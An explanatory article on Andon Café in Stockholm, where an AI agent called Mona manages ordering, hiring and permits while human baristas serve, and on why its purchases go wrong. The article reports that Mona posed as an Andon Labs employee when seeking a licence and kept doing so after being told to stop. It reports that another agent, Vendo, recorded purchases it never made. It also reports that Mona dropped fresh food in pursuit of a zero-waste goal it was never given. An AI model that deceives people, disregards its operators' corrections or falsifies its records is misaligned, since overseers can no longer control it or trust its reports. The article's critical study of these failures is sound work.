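# An AI agent as café manager: how Andon Café in Stockholm is run, and where AI management of a physical business fails

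## What is Andon Café, and what does it mean that an AI runs it?

Andon Café is a coffee shop that opened in April 2026 at Norrbackagatan 48 in Vasastan, a residential district of Stockholm. Human baristas make the drinks and serve the customers, while an artificial intelligence (AI) system called Mona manages the café. Mona hired the baristas, drew up the menu and orders the stock. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by giving them real businesses to run, set up the café as an experiment and provided the starting money.

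Andon Café looks like an ordinary coffee shop from the street. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, based on a visit in June 2026, describes a coffee-bean logo over the door, a black awning, and outdoor tables among a few potted conifers. AFP's *An experimental cafe run by AI opens in Stockholm* (2026) describes grey walls inside and a few tables with small plants. The menu has avocado toast, ham and cheese sandwiches, cinnamon and cardamom buns, and the usual coffees. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* also lists a house drink called "The Andon". The sign is small, and Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) retells the story of a visitor who walked past the entrance twice before he found it.

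Visitors can tell that an AI runs the café from a large screen showing its revenue and balance in real time, and from a telephone on which customers can talk to the manager, Mona. Customers can order from Mona or from the barista, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a fuller printing of the AFP report. Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, spoke to Mona on the telephone for press photographers in the spring. But the Nextgov/FCW reporter picked it up in June and heard nothing, so the barista relayed the questions. By November, callers got only an automatic answer about opening hours, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese retelling of a later visit.

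### What kind of thing Mona is

Mona is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to what it receives. The models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. If someone asks a language model what a small café should sell, it will write a sensible list, but it will not buy the bread, and it does nothing more until somebody types again.

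An AI agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly, with a goal and with tools, so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The tools may include email, a web browser or a payment card. A tool call is one instruction from the model to outside software. To order bread, for instance, the model writes a line in a fixed format that names the "send email" tool and gives the bakery's address and the text of the order. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and gives the model the result, and later the bakery's reply, as new text, which the model uses to produce the next step. Hiring a barista takes many such steps, from the advertisement through the applications and the interview to the offer. Business Today reported in April that Mona, the AI manager, works in cycles of roughly 30 minutes and is dormant in between, so the manager is probably inactive when a customer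 comes in.

The agent works only from text, or from material that software has converted into a form the model can process. It can take in only a limited amount at once, and this limit is called the context window. The instructions, the baristas' messages, the sales figures and the record of yesterday's order all have to fit inside it. When old text drops out, the model loses the information in it, such as an order for napkins. A human manager who forgot the order would still come across the boxes, but Mona is not physically in the café.

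Operators work around the limit by storing notes and records outside the context window, but these help only if the agent looks them up. Andon Labs had run into this problem before the café, when it had AI agents run office vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that could write themselves notes but still gave customers false information, sometimes because the correct information no longer fitted in the window and sometimes because the agent had not used the tool that would have checked it. Hanna Petersson told Brooks (2026) that she suspects the context window also contributed to the café's ordering mistakes, in the Associated Press report *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*.

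The remaining term is the token, which is the unit a model reads and writes in, either a word or a fragment of one. The company that provides the model charges by the token, so every supplier's email Mona reads and every message it writes to a barista adds a little to the bill. This cost is the closest thing the café has to a manager's salary. On many days it equals or exceeds the takings, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

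At Andon Café, people do the physical work and an AI does the office work. "Everything in the background is by an AI," Hanna Petersson told Euronews (Farrant, 2026, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*). In a robot coffee bar, by contrast, a machine makes the drinks while people choose the menu, buy the beans and keep the accounts.

An AI runs the café in the sense that it makes the everyday management decisions without waiting for a person, inside a business that people own and can take back. Andon Labs signed the lease itself, so the line in its announcement that it then "gave it to an AI named Mona" is figurative (lukaspetersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, talks of zero human "decision-makers", but Fortune (2026) notes that the agents still need people for physical work, and that at Andon Market, the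 company's AI-managed shop in San Francisco, those people are formally employees of Andon Labs. People can also still overrule Mona. Hanna Petersson told AFP that Mona had set a good salary for the baristas and that the company would have stepped in if it had not. According to Nextgov/FCW, someone from Andon Labs who lives near the café also looks after the till and the technical side, though she seldom comes by.

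### Why Andon Labs opened a café

Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded Andon Labs. Y Combinator, one of its investors, lists the start-up in its profile *Andon Labs* as founded in 2023, based in San Francisco and having a team of ten. The company has worked with the language-model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Brooks reports that it describes its work as "stress-testing" agents with "real tools and real money" to prepare for a future in which AI runs whole organisations.

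Hanna Petersson says the company expects AI to become a large part of the job market. It opened the café to find out what goes wrong, and which ethical questions come up, when an AI employs people, before such employers are common. The founders also doubt a common safeguard against unreliable AI, which is to keep a "human in the loop" who checks or approves what the system does. Andon Labs calls safety of that kind "a mirage" in its Y Combinator profile. Business Today summarises its thesis as being that human checking will fail once AI systems do enough of the work, so the question worth studying is how to make them behave well when they run things on their own. On this view, the company would learn little from an agent that a person constantly corrected.

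People can accept the forecast that begins this argument and still object to the experiment, as the software developer Willison (2026) did on 5 May in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. He objected that suppliers and officials spend time on the agent's mistakes without having agreed to take part, and he wants a human to remain in the loop for any action that reaches them. Andon Labs' forecast does not really answer this objection, because a company can study what an agent would have sent without sending it. Andon Labs could reply that it also wants to observe how suppliers really react. That reply has some force, but the suppliers still have not agreed to take part.

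Andon Labs did not believe the technology was ready when it opened the café. In its August 2025 safety report, the company wrote that its agents were "clearly not ready for managing businesses by themselves"; they used tools well and handled small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and general judgement. About eight months later, it put one in charge of the café. Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona* reports that Andon Labs sees the project more as an experiment than as a business idea, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the company denies the café is a commercial venture.

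Mona's instructions nevertheless begin with profit. Hanna Petersson told Brooks that the team had instructed the agent to try to run the café profitably, to be friendly and easygoing, to figure out the operational details by itself, and to ask for new tools if it needed them. The profit goal gives the agent something definite to aim at and the company a way to measure its performance, even if the company could live with a loss. The last instruction matters because it lets the agent ask for more powers, which people at Andon Labs decide whether to grant. Petersson's summary includes no spending limit per order and no rule about when Mona may message staff, but she gave it orally, and the written instructions may well be longer.

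### From the lease to November 2026

No report gives the date of the lease. The earliest firm date is 15 March 2026, the starting date for the figures on the café's wall screen, which begin at 300,000 kronor (about $28,000). Over the next few weeks, Mona applied for permits, arranged electricity and internet contracts and looked for staff. Kajetan Grzelczak, one of the two baristas Mona hired, told AFP that he first thought the job advertisement was a joke because it had appeared on 1 April.

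The café probably opened on 18 April. Business Today gives that date, as does *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* on the coffee trade site Qahwa World. Neither source is strong. Business Today writes that Mona "went live" on the 18th, which must mean the café opened, because the agent had already been recruiting for weeks. Qahwa World dates the first news of the experiment to 1 May, two days after AFP's report. AFP and the Associated Press, whose reporters visited the café, say only "mid-April". But the 18th fits with Andon Labs' own account of the set-up and first two weeks, which was online by 5 May, when Willison linked to it. Kenh14 gives the launch date as June, which is certainly wrong.

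News outlets covered the café quickly. AFP photographed it on 27 April and published its story on 29 April, and Euronews followed on 30 April. The Associated Press visited on 5 May, according to its photo captions (2026), and published its story on 11 May. A Nextgov/FCW reporter visited in June, and the outlet published Tuutti's article in November.

The language model changed between the May and June visits. The spring reports mostly name Google's Gemini, and Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* adds that it was "reportedly" Gemini 3.1 Pro. Business Today noticed that some visitors and social media posts named Anthropic's Claude instead. They may have been thinking of Andon Labs' earlier projects. According to Brooks, Claude ran both the vending machine business and the San Francisco shop. In June the screen by the café door read GPT 5.5, an OpenAI model. Grzelczak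 believed Andon Labs had switched to see how differently the new model would manage a business. Kenh14 writes that the company moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model to help the café through the winter, which may be a second change or an imprecise account of the first.

At least two different models have therefore worked as "Mona", so the date of an incident matters when judging what it shows. The well-known surplus of canned tomatoes and rubber gloves dates from the Gemini period, while an OpenAI model was in charge when pastries were missing in November. Grzelczak found that the manager asked about remaining stock much more often after the switch, and he attributed this to the new model. He may be right, but by June the café also had far less money in the bank, which would give any manager a reason to check stock more often.

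The café was still open in November 2026. Tuutti's article of 12 November reports that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days. Kenh14's retelling describes a barista, Rubel Ali, who had been there since April, working beside an almost empty food display. Andon Labs had given no end date when the Associated Press visited in May.

### How much one café can prove

Brooks reports that Andon Labs describes the café as a "controlled experiment". The phrase can mean that the company limits the stakes, but the experiment has no control in the scientific sense, which would be a café on a similar street with the same starting money and a human manager. A hard-to-find entrance and strong local competition would reduce sales under any manager, while many of the first customers came only because an AI was in charge.

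The four news articles also share sources, so they are closer to one or two independent observations than to four. Grzelczak and Hanna Petersson appear in the AFP, Euronews and Associated Press reports, and several of their remarks to AFP and Euronews match almost word for word. Dagens PS took its quotations from Euronews. Two of the reports include the same customer, Urja Risal, described as a student in one and an AI researcher in the other.

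Andon Labs, which operates the café, chooses what to publish about it and gains from attention. Andon Labs and BASIS's *Andon Labs x BASIS*, the page for a recruiting event, mentions the café in its pitch to prospective technical interns. The company has little reason to hide failures, because its business is finding faults in AI agents, and reporters have seen some of the evidence themselves, including surplus goods on a shelf, the falling balance on the screen and a menu with most of its items unavailable. However, it has more reason to publicize an order for 6,000 napkins than a correct order for milk, so readers can learn from the published record that a kind of mistake happens, but hardly ever how often.

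## How does the agent manage the café, and which decisions stay with people?

Mona manages the café in short bursts of work about 30 minutes apart, when it reviews its tasks, answers email and makes decisions, according to an April article in Business Today. Qahwa World's *The café run by AI just ordered 3,000 pairs of gloves* (2026) gives the same interval in late May, but it cites only "media reports" and may be repeating the April article. At that rate, Mona works about 48 times a day, including at night.

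Neither article explains the interval, but the reason is probably token cost, since the model has to process its instructions and recent messages again each time it starts, even if nothing has happened in the café. A shorter interval would give people quicker replies but cost more.

### One working cycle

Reporters have described only the outline of Mona's cycle, but agents of this kind generally go through the same steps. A timer in ordinary software starts the model and gives it the standing instructions, a list of the available tools and whatever has arrived since the last cycle, all as text. At the café, the new material would be emails, messages from the baristas and sales from the till. For anything older, the agent has to check its stored memory, where it may find a note that it ordered bread at noon. If it never wrote the note, or doesn't look for it, it may order the bread again.

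The model then chooses an action, makes a tool call, and uses the result to choose the next action. One cycle can include many calls. For example, the model might open the bakery's email, look up yesterday's sales, send an order, and save a note about the order. When the model makes no further call, the software stops it until the next start.

Stored notes can also be wrong. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune editors and reporters sent requests to Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, which had to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the event. A false note does more harm than a missing one because an agent that checks its records treats the purchase as done and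 moves on.

Mona has struggled to track things much smaller than a stockroom. Nextgov/FCW reports that Grzelczak beat it at chess when it gave up after a few moves because it could not keep track of where the pieces were. A chess position takes only a few lines of text, so a full context window probably doesn't fully explain the failure. The agent also has to update its record of the board after every move and work from the latest version.

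The 30-minute interval probably applies to Mona's routine checks but not to every exchange. In the spring, a visitor emailed Mona to complain that the café was hard to find and got no answer while he was there, which fits the interval. But nobody could hold a telephone conversation with half an hour between replies, so the café's telephone, when it worked, must have started the model separately. In June, Grzelczak relayed two questions from the Nextgov/FCW reporter, one after the other, and Mona answered both during the visit. Messages from staff may start the agent at once, or Andon Labs may have shortened the interval by then.

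### Channels, payments and sub-agents

Mona deals with suppliers, customers and officials mostly by email, and the café's website lists an email address for it, according to The Northern Voices. It communicates with the baristas on Slack, a workplace messaging service (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*). It advertises jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed, uses wholesalers' ordering systems, and deals with Swedish authorities through their online services. It joined Grzelczak's job interview on Zoom with audio only.

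Mona spends the café's money, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether the agent has a card, pays invoices through a bank or needs a person to release larger sums. Mona regularly asks Grzelczak to pay for things out of his own pocket, according to the AFP text in The Express Tribune (2026). An agent can enter a card number on a website, but it needs a person to pay at a shop counter.

The name "Mona" may cover several agents. Lichtenberg reports that each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent, which he compares to a mechanical chief executive, and sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. A sub-agent is a separate run of a language model that does part of the work with its own instructions and context window. This keeps a long exchange with a bakery from filling up the lead agent's window, but each agent knows only what the others pass on. Mona once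 accepted a booking for a 150-person event and did not tell the staff, according to Nextgov/FCW. The article does not identify the cause, which could have been a failed handover between agents or a single agent that did not send a message.

### One bread order, from low stock to delivery

If the café is running out of sandwich bread, Mona can order more itself, but it depends on a person in the café at five points before and after the order.

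The first is the stock count, which a barista has to do by hand and type into Slack. The agent can see from sales figures how many sandwiches the café sold, but not how much food went mouldy or was dropped. By June, Mona was asking for these counts down to the box. It also asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. But when the reporter tried to buy a cinnamon bun, there were none because Mona had not ordered any, and a sales record does not show whether customers did not want a bun or could not get one.

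Once Mona has the count, it can look up the supplier and the usual quantity and send the order. This step is all text, so it should suit a language model best, but Mona has trouble with timing because bakeries have a daily deadline. PYMNTS reports that by early May Mona had missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had paid for expensive emergency deliveries from a grocery service. The 30-minute cycle is very unlikely to be the cause, since it gives Mona dozens of chances to order before each deadline.

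Someone then has to let the driver in. Mona once scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, but the driver had no code, no key and nowhere to leave the boxes. PYMNTS describes what may be the same delivery, an emergency order that arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on his day off. Mona could have asked the staff beforehand who would be there. A person who had worked in the building would probably have thought of the locked door without asking.

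After the delivery, a barista has to unpack the boxes and compare the contents with the order. If the bakery has sent half the bread, or the wrong kind, its invoice may still list the full order. Mona will then record bread that the café does not have, and the error will remain until somebody corrects it.

Brooks reports that if no bread arrives, the baristas take sandwiches off the menu. They have to tell Mona this, or the agent may conclude from the lack of sales that customers didn't want sandwiches that day.

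The café used to prepare sandwiches in advance, and Grzelczak noticed that they went bad before anyone bought them. He told Mona, who agreed to stop. Mona could have learned from the sales figures alone that few sandwiches were selling, but not that the unsold ones were being thrown away.

A camera over the shelves could replace some of these messages, but it would not unlock the door. The press accounts mention no such camera, and adding one would involve some paperwork. The *Checklist for starting a restaurant, cafe, food truck or other food service* on verksamt.se, the Swedish authorities' website for businesses, lists camera surveillance among the plans that require separate steps from the owner.

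### How Mona opened the café

Mona's first job was to read the lease. The agent turned it into a prioritised list of tasks, according to PYMNTS's summary of a 4 May post by Andon Labs. The critical ones were registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a deposit of about $13,000 on time. Language models are well suited to extracting duties and dates from long documents.

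The agent arranged a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World. That is a long commitment for an experiment with no fixed length, and a cautious owner might have wanted to approve it. The press accounts do not report whether anyone at Andon Labs did.

A Swedish café must take different steps for alcohol, tobacco, music, an outdoor terrace, signs and rebuilding work, according to Verksamt.se. The owner enters the café's plans in a checklist and receives a summary of the permits to apply for. The checklist is available only in Swedish, which would be no obstacle to a model trained on Swedish text. Mona secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, Brooks reports, and filed the paperwork for tax registration, according to Business Today. The police sent back Mona's first application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen.

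Mona also found the suppliers and opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It chose the coffee beans, wrote the menu and set the prices. Nova News reports that the agent worked out for itself that it needed a person to make the coffee. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* reports that it also invited applicants to face-to-face interviews, although it could not meet them in person.

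This is a lot of administration for an agent to complete in a few weeks, and most of it succeeded. Results such as approved permits don't on their own show how much people at Andon Labs helped Mona, but Swedish identity checks give some indication.

### BankID

Mona cannot have a BankID because it is not a person and has no Swedish personal identity number. BankID is the electronic identity that people in Sweden use to log in to online services, sign documents and file their tax returns. A group of private banks controls it, according to Fortune's *Why going cashless has turned Sweden from one of the safest countries* (2024). A bank issues a BankID to an individual customer with an identity number, and the customer confirms each login or signature on their own device.

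Mona can fill in a form behind a BankID login only if a person opens it, and a person has to sign it. Andon Labs notes, in a post quoted by Willison, that the police service for outdoor seating did not require BankID, which suggests that the company had encountered the requirement elsewhere. The press accounts do not identify the forms that needed it or the people who dealt with them. For any such form, somebody must have used their own BankID or found another route, such as a paper application.

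BankID therefore works as a human sign-off that Andon Labs did not design. The person who signs can read the form first and refuse, or sign without reading it, which makes the check a formality. The check also applies only where an authority or company requires it. The outdoor seating application went to the police with a sketch that Mona had made without seeing the pavement. A signatory might not have caught the problem, but one who had visited the café could have compared the sketch with the street.

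### Who decides what

The table below separates four roles that the phrase "run by an AI" combines. For example, Mona may make a decision that a person proposed or that only a person can carry out. "Not reported" means that the press accounts and Andon Labs' published statements don't identify who fills a role.

| Decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who carries out | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
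| Menu | Mona and the baristas | Mona; the baristas for items they add | Baristas | Baristas, when an ingredient is missing |
| Prices | Mona | Mona | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ordering | Mona, from the baristas' counts; baristas can ask for equipment | Mona | Mona orders, suppliers deliver, baristas unpack | Not reported |
| Rota | Mona; baristas request holidays | Mona, according to a single weak source | Baristas | Not reported |
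| Hiring | Mona | Mona | Mona makes the offer; Andon Labs is the employer | Not reported |
| Pay | Mona | Mona | Not reported | Andon Labs |
| Permits | Mona | The authority concerned | Mona applies; a person signs where BankID is required | Not reported |
| Food preparation | Mona and the baristas | Mona, usually on the baristas' advice | Baristas | Not reported |
| Emergencies | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

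Andon Labs could in principle overrule Mona on every decision in the table, because it can change the agent's instructions, take away a tool or switch the agent off. The last column names the company only for pay because that is the only decision where it has publicly said what it would have done.

The evidence is weakest for the rota. All Things Nordic's *Stockholm's AI Coffee Experiment* (2026) lists "scheduling" among Mona's tasks but does not explain whether this means the baristas' shifts. The AFP text in The Tico Times' *Sweden Experiments with a Cafe Run Entirely by AI* (2026) offers some support, since Grzelczak complains in it that Mona forgets his holiday requests. Staff evidently send such requests to the agent, though it is unclear who has the final word on them.

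The evidence on prices is better. Besides setting the menu prices, Mona negotiated special deals, including one in which a customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away. PYMNTS mentions no human approval for that deal. Such a discount commits the café to serving hundreds of drinks later, so it is a larger decision than the price of one latte.

The empty row for emergencies matters more than the other gaps. An Andon Labs employee nearby for technical problems would not help much if a customer had an allergic reaction. The barista would presumably call an ambulance and tell Mona afterwards. It is less clear who would then decide whether to throw away the food, close the café or warn earlier customers. Mona could draft the warning, but it might be dormant when the customer fell ill, and its only information would be what the barista had written.

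### Is there really no human decision-maker?

Lukas Petersson told Fortune in June that the café has zero human decision-makers, which fairly describes much of its everyday work. Nobody at Andon Labs appears to choose the bread supplier or decide how many napkins to buy.

The claim is harder to defend for pay, because Hanna Petersson told AFP that Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had set a bad salary. To do this, somebody at the company had to know the salary, have a view of what was too low and be able to change it, so leaving the salary alone was also a human decision.

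Lukas Petersson could reply that a company's board can overrule its chief executive, yet people still say the chief executive runs the company. This reasonably defends the claim that Mona runs the café, but not the stronger claim that there is no human decision-maker, because board members are human decision-makers.

Andon Labs also decides which model runs Mona, and its switch from Gemini to GPT 5.5 affected the café more than most of Mona's own decisions. The switch in effect gave the café a new manager. Grzelczak had found the earlier Mona flexible and slow to insist.

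Telling the agent to change its behaviour has worked less well. Fresh Cup reports that Mona pretended to be an Andon Labs employee while seeking an alcohol licence, and did so again after the company told it to stop. An instruction is only more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it. To be certain of stopping a particular kind of email, Andon Labs has to block it in software or have a person review each one before it is sent.

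The baristas also make decisions, although Lukas Petersson's claim leaves them out. Grzelczak told Euronews, which Dagens PS cites, that he has great freedom to express his opinions and add his own items to the menu. He and his colleague also decide what to take off the menu when the bread is missing. But Mona seems to control the spending. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate.

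Mona's mistakes are the best evidence that people at Andon Labs don't quietly do much of the agent's work. A person who checked Mona's messages before they went out would probably have stopped the 5 a.m. delivery, or told the baristas about the event for 150 people. Andon Labs might have noticed such mistakes and let them happen, since it wants to study them, but even then people were not managing the café. There is no comparable evidence for the weeks before the opening, when the work was mostly paperwork and at least some of it may have needed a person's BankID. In its announcement, the company was more cautious than its co-founder was in June. It promised to show both what AI can do and "where human judgment is still needed", as lukaspetersson quotes it.

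Lukas Petersson also told Fortune that the café had passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. If so, that suggests the working conditions are acceptable, but it does not show that an AI created them without human help. PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs formally employs every worker at the café, and the company has promised that nobody's livelihood depends on Mona's judgement alone. To keep that promise, a person would have to approve any decision to dismiss a barista.

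## Why does the agent buy the wrong things?

Kajetan Grzelczak displays Mona's oddest purchases on a shelf where customers can see them. He told Euronews (2026) that he made this "wall of shame" as a present for the manager. In late April it held 10 litres of oil, 15 kilograms of canned tomatoes and 9 litres of canned coconut milk. Andon Labs also lists 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and industrial-sized bin bags in the post that Willison quotes. The Associated Press article in The New Indian Express adds four first-aid kits.

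Mona also makes mistakes when ordering perishable food. In its first week of stocking the café, it ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. It orders far too much bread on some days and misses the bakeries' deadlines on others. Bread may well have cost more than the napkins, because it goes stale and constantly needs replacing, but neither Andon Labs nor the reporters give quantities.

Andon Labs says Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tomatoes, while Grzelczak counted 15. The shelf may have held only part of the purchase, or Mona may have bought more after he spoke to reporters.

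The order for 6,000 napkins is less absurd than it sounds. Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek version of the AFP report, gives a figure of about 50 to 80 customers a day in the first week. At one napkin each, the order would last 75 to 120 days. That is a nuisance in a small café with little storage, but plenty of owners buy paper goods for a whole season. The order looks much worse now partly because the café has fewer customers. Tuutti reports fewer than ten purchases on most days by November, and at that rate the same stock would last more than a year and a half.

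Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that the ordering problems are likely due to Mona's "limited context window". When the record of an old order drops out of the window, she said, "she completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". This would explain why Mona buys things the café already has, but not why Mona buys things the café cannot use. The known errors seem to have four causes: Mona loses track of earlier orders, knows too little about the kitchen, misses deadlines and pursues the wrong goal. Petersson's explanation fits the forgotten orders well, but the other errors only in part.

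### Losing track of earlier orders

The best evidence for her explanation is that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours. The café paid $106 in delivery fees for them, according to PYMNTS. A manager who remembered ordering cups in the morning would not normally order from the same firm again that afternoon. Mona may have bought the four first-aid kits for the same reason, finding no record of an earlier purchase each time it read that a workplace needs one. It could equally have ordered all four at once.

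However, two days is a short time for an order to drop out of a language model's context. Google's Pro models, one of which reportedly ran Mona in the spring, can take in about a million tokens, and a small café is unlikely to produce that much email in 48 hours. Andon Labs may have given Mona a much smaller context window to save on token costs. If so, the limit comes partly from the company's budget, and a newer model would not necessarily remove it.

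Mona may also have remembered all ten orders but failed to combine them. If a barista reported that cups were low and, a few hours later, that lids were low, an agent that handles each message as it arrives would order twice and pay for two deliveries. Ten orders for different things would point to this kind of poor planning rather than to lost records, which would produce repeat orders for the same things. Andon Labs must have the invoices, but neither PYMNTS nor the passage that Willison quotes lists what Mona bought.

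The totals for napkins and gloves also don't show whether forgetting was the cause. Several ordinary orders could add up to 6,000 napkins if Mona kept losing the record of the last one. But a single order could also reach that number if Mona misread the pack size and, for example, ordered three cases instead of three packs, since catering wholesalers often sell by the case.

Mona's corrections also give some support to Petersson's explanation. Andon Labs writes that when the agent makes a mistake, it often sends a supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. One would be enough, so Mona may have written each email without seeing the earlier ones. The emails also show that Mona can sometimes recognise a bad order after placing it. Unless a barista pointed out the error, Mona probably had the information it needed before ordering and did not check it.

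### Buying for a kitchen it has never seen

Lost text explains the egg order less well, because Mona bought the eggs in the first week, when it had little ordering history to forget. It may have lost a list of the kitchen's equipment, or never received one. Petersson's explanation would cover a lost list, but not Mona's response when the baristas said they could not cook the eggs. Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the baristas had to point out that the eggs would probably explode.

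Many of the high-speed ovens that cafés use to heat sandwiches combine hot air with microwaves. An egg heated that way in its shell can burst as steam builds up inside. Warnings about eggs in microwaves are common, so the language model's training text very probably included them, but the model failed to apply them to this oven. The baristas' message was already in its context, so a larger context window would have made no difference.

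Mona noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling before the baristas could use them, so it ordered canned ones for the sandwiches. This was a bad remedy because canned tomatoes are soft and wet and would soak the bread. In a wholesaler's catalogue, though, they look like the same ingredient with a longer shelf life and a lower price. The context window is again a poor explanation, because Mona must have had the spoilage in its context when it ordered the replacement.

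Mona could have avoided some of these purchases without knowing the kitchen better. Newsbeast reports that Grzelczak told AFP it was a shame the oil and tomatoes could not be used in anything on the menu, which Mona had written itself. Mona could have found this out before sending the order by comparing the shopping list with the menu, since both are text. If the menu was no longer in its context window, Mona should have looked it up. This is a memory problem in Petersson's sense, but storing a copy of the menu and checking it before each order would solve it.

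### Missing the deadline for bread

By early May, Mona had missed five deadlines with its main wholesaler, probably more because of timing than memory. Unlike a person, who can check the clock all morning, Mona is inactive between its working cycles, and when it starts it knows the time only if the software includes it in the input. To order bread on time, it has to read the time, find the deadline and put the order ahead of whatever else has arrived. Mona could have failed to find the deadline if the bakery's terms came in an old email that had dropped out of its context window. But the limited window is a weak explanation for five misses, because a daily deadline is a single line of text that rarely changes, and after the first missed delivery Mona could have saved it in its notes or asked Andon Labs to add it to the standing instructions.

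Mona may also have missed order deadlines while waiting for a stock count, since a barista with a queue of customers may not send one in time. No report attributes a missed order to a late count, but the café's division of work makes such delays plausible, and perfect memory in the language model would not prevent them.

The shortages could cause some of the surpluses. For example, Mona might miss Monday's deadline, buy emergency bread for Tuesday and then order extra for Wednesday to avoid running out again. That late order would leave the café with no sandwiches on one day and stale bread two days later.

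### The end of fresh food

By November the café had too little food. The barista Rubel Ali said that Mona had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer, according to Kenh14. Mona did this because the café was throwing away a lot of unsold pastries. The only food left was a chocolate ball wrapped in plastic, which keeps for a long time at room temperature. Ali said that office workers and families with children came in at lunchtime, asked for food and walked out, saying they would not come back.

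There is good evidence that the counter was empty, but Mona's reason for it is poorly supported. In June, the Nextgov/FCW reporter had already found no cinnamon buns and little else from the menu, and Tuutti's figure for November fits a café with little to sell. The reason comes only from Kenh14, a Vietnamese retelling that gets the month of the café's opening wrong. It paraphrases Mona's aim of cutting waste to absolutely zero and quotes no message from the agent. Ali worked at the café and was in a good position to know what Mona had told the staff, but his explanation has been translated at least once.

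In June the Nextgov/FCW reporter attributed the missing buns to forgetfulness. If Mona was already cutting back on fresh food by then, it may have chosen not to order them, and a customer couldn't have told the difference.

If Kenh14 is right about the reason, Mona was pursuing the wrong goal, one that Andon Labs had not given it. The company told the agent to run the café profitably, according to the Associated Press, or to make it bring in money, according to AFP. Waste is only one of several costs that affect a café's profit, but Mona seems to have treated eliminating it as the goal.

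An agent in Mona's position could plausibly shift from one goal to the other. Its records include a pastry that ends up in the bin, because the bakery sends an invoice and the barista reports it unsold, but not a customer who finds nothing to eat and leaves. Mona had responded to spoilage in much the same way in April, when it replaced fresh tomatoes with canned ones. A Google model was running the café then and an OpenAI model in the summer, so the habit may come more from the information the manager receives than from a peculiarity of one model, though two cases are limited evidence.

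In a post quoted by InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав'ярнею* (2026), the Ukrainian restaurateur Artem Yatsenko argues that the AI is not stupid, but that its makers told it to run a café without giving it proper limits. This is a fair criticism of the napkin and glove purchases, since a cap on each order would have caught them. It applies less well to the missing pastries, because ordering nothing doesn't exceed any spending limit. To prevent that, Andon Labs would have needed a different rule, such as a minimum amount of food on the counter.

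Mona stopped ordering in response to recent waste that was still in its context window, so the window's limited size probably did not cause the decision. But it may help explain why the decision lasted. If Mona meant to pause the orders for a quiet week in July, the reason for the pause could have dropped out of the window while the rule stayed in its notes. The spring sales figures, which would have shown that people do buy buns, may have dropped out too.

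### An invented example: how many buns to order

A café has to expect some waste to make money from fresh food. Retailers have a standard calculation for this, called the newsvendor rule after the newspaper seller who must buy papers in the morning and cannot return unsold ones at night. The figures below are invented and do not come from Andon Café.

Suppose a cinnamon bun costs the café 15 kronor and sells for 40, and the baristas throw away whatever is left at closing time. On any day customers want 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 buns, and each number is equally likely. A bun too few loses the café 25 kronor of profit. A bun too many loses it the 15 kronor it paid. The rule is to stock up to the point where the chance of meeting the whole day's demand reaches

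25 / (25 + 15) = 0.625.

With 8 buns the café can serve everybody on three days out of five, a chance of 0.6, which is slightly too low. With 10 buns the chance is 0.8, so the café should order 10.

The tenth bun shows the reasoning behind the rule. It sells only if customers want 10 or 12, which happens on 40% of days. On average it earns 0.4 × 25 = 10 kronor and loses 0.6 × 15 = 9 kronor, so it is just worth buying. An eleventh bun would sell on only 20% of days, earning 5 kronor on average and losing 12.

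| Buns ordered | Average sold | Average thrown away | Average daily profit (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 134 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 152 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 154 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 140 |

The most profitable order earns an expected 154 kronor a day, but it wastes an average of 2.4 buns, nearly a quarter of what the café buys. A manager who looked only at waste would consider this order a failure. But a dislike of waste doesn't by itself justify ordering no buns, which earns nothing, because the café could order 4, waste none and earn 100 kronor.

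The table also shows that a manager who ordered 8 buns, the average demand, would earn only 2 kronor a day less than with the best choice. Mona can therefore get the calculation slightly wrong, as long as it keeps ordering.

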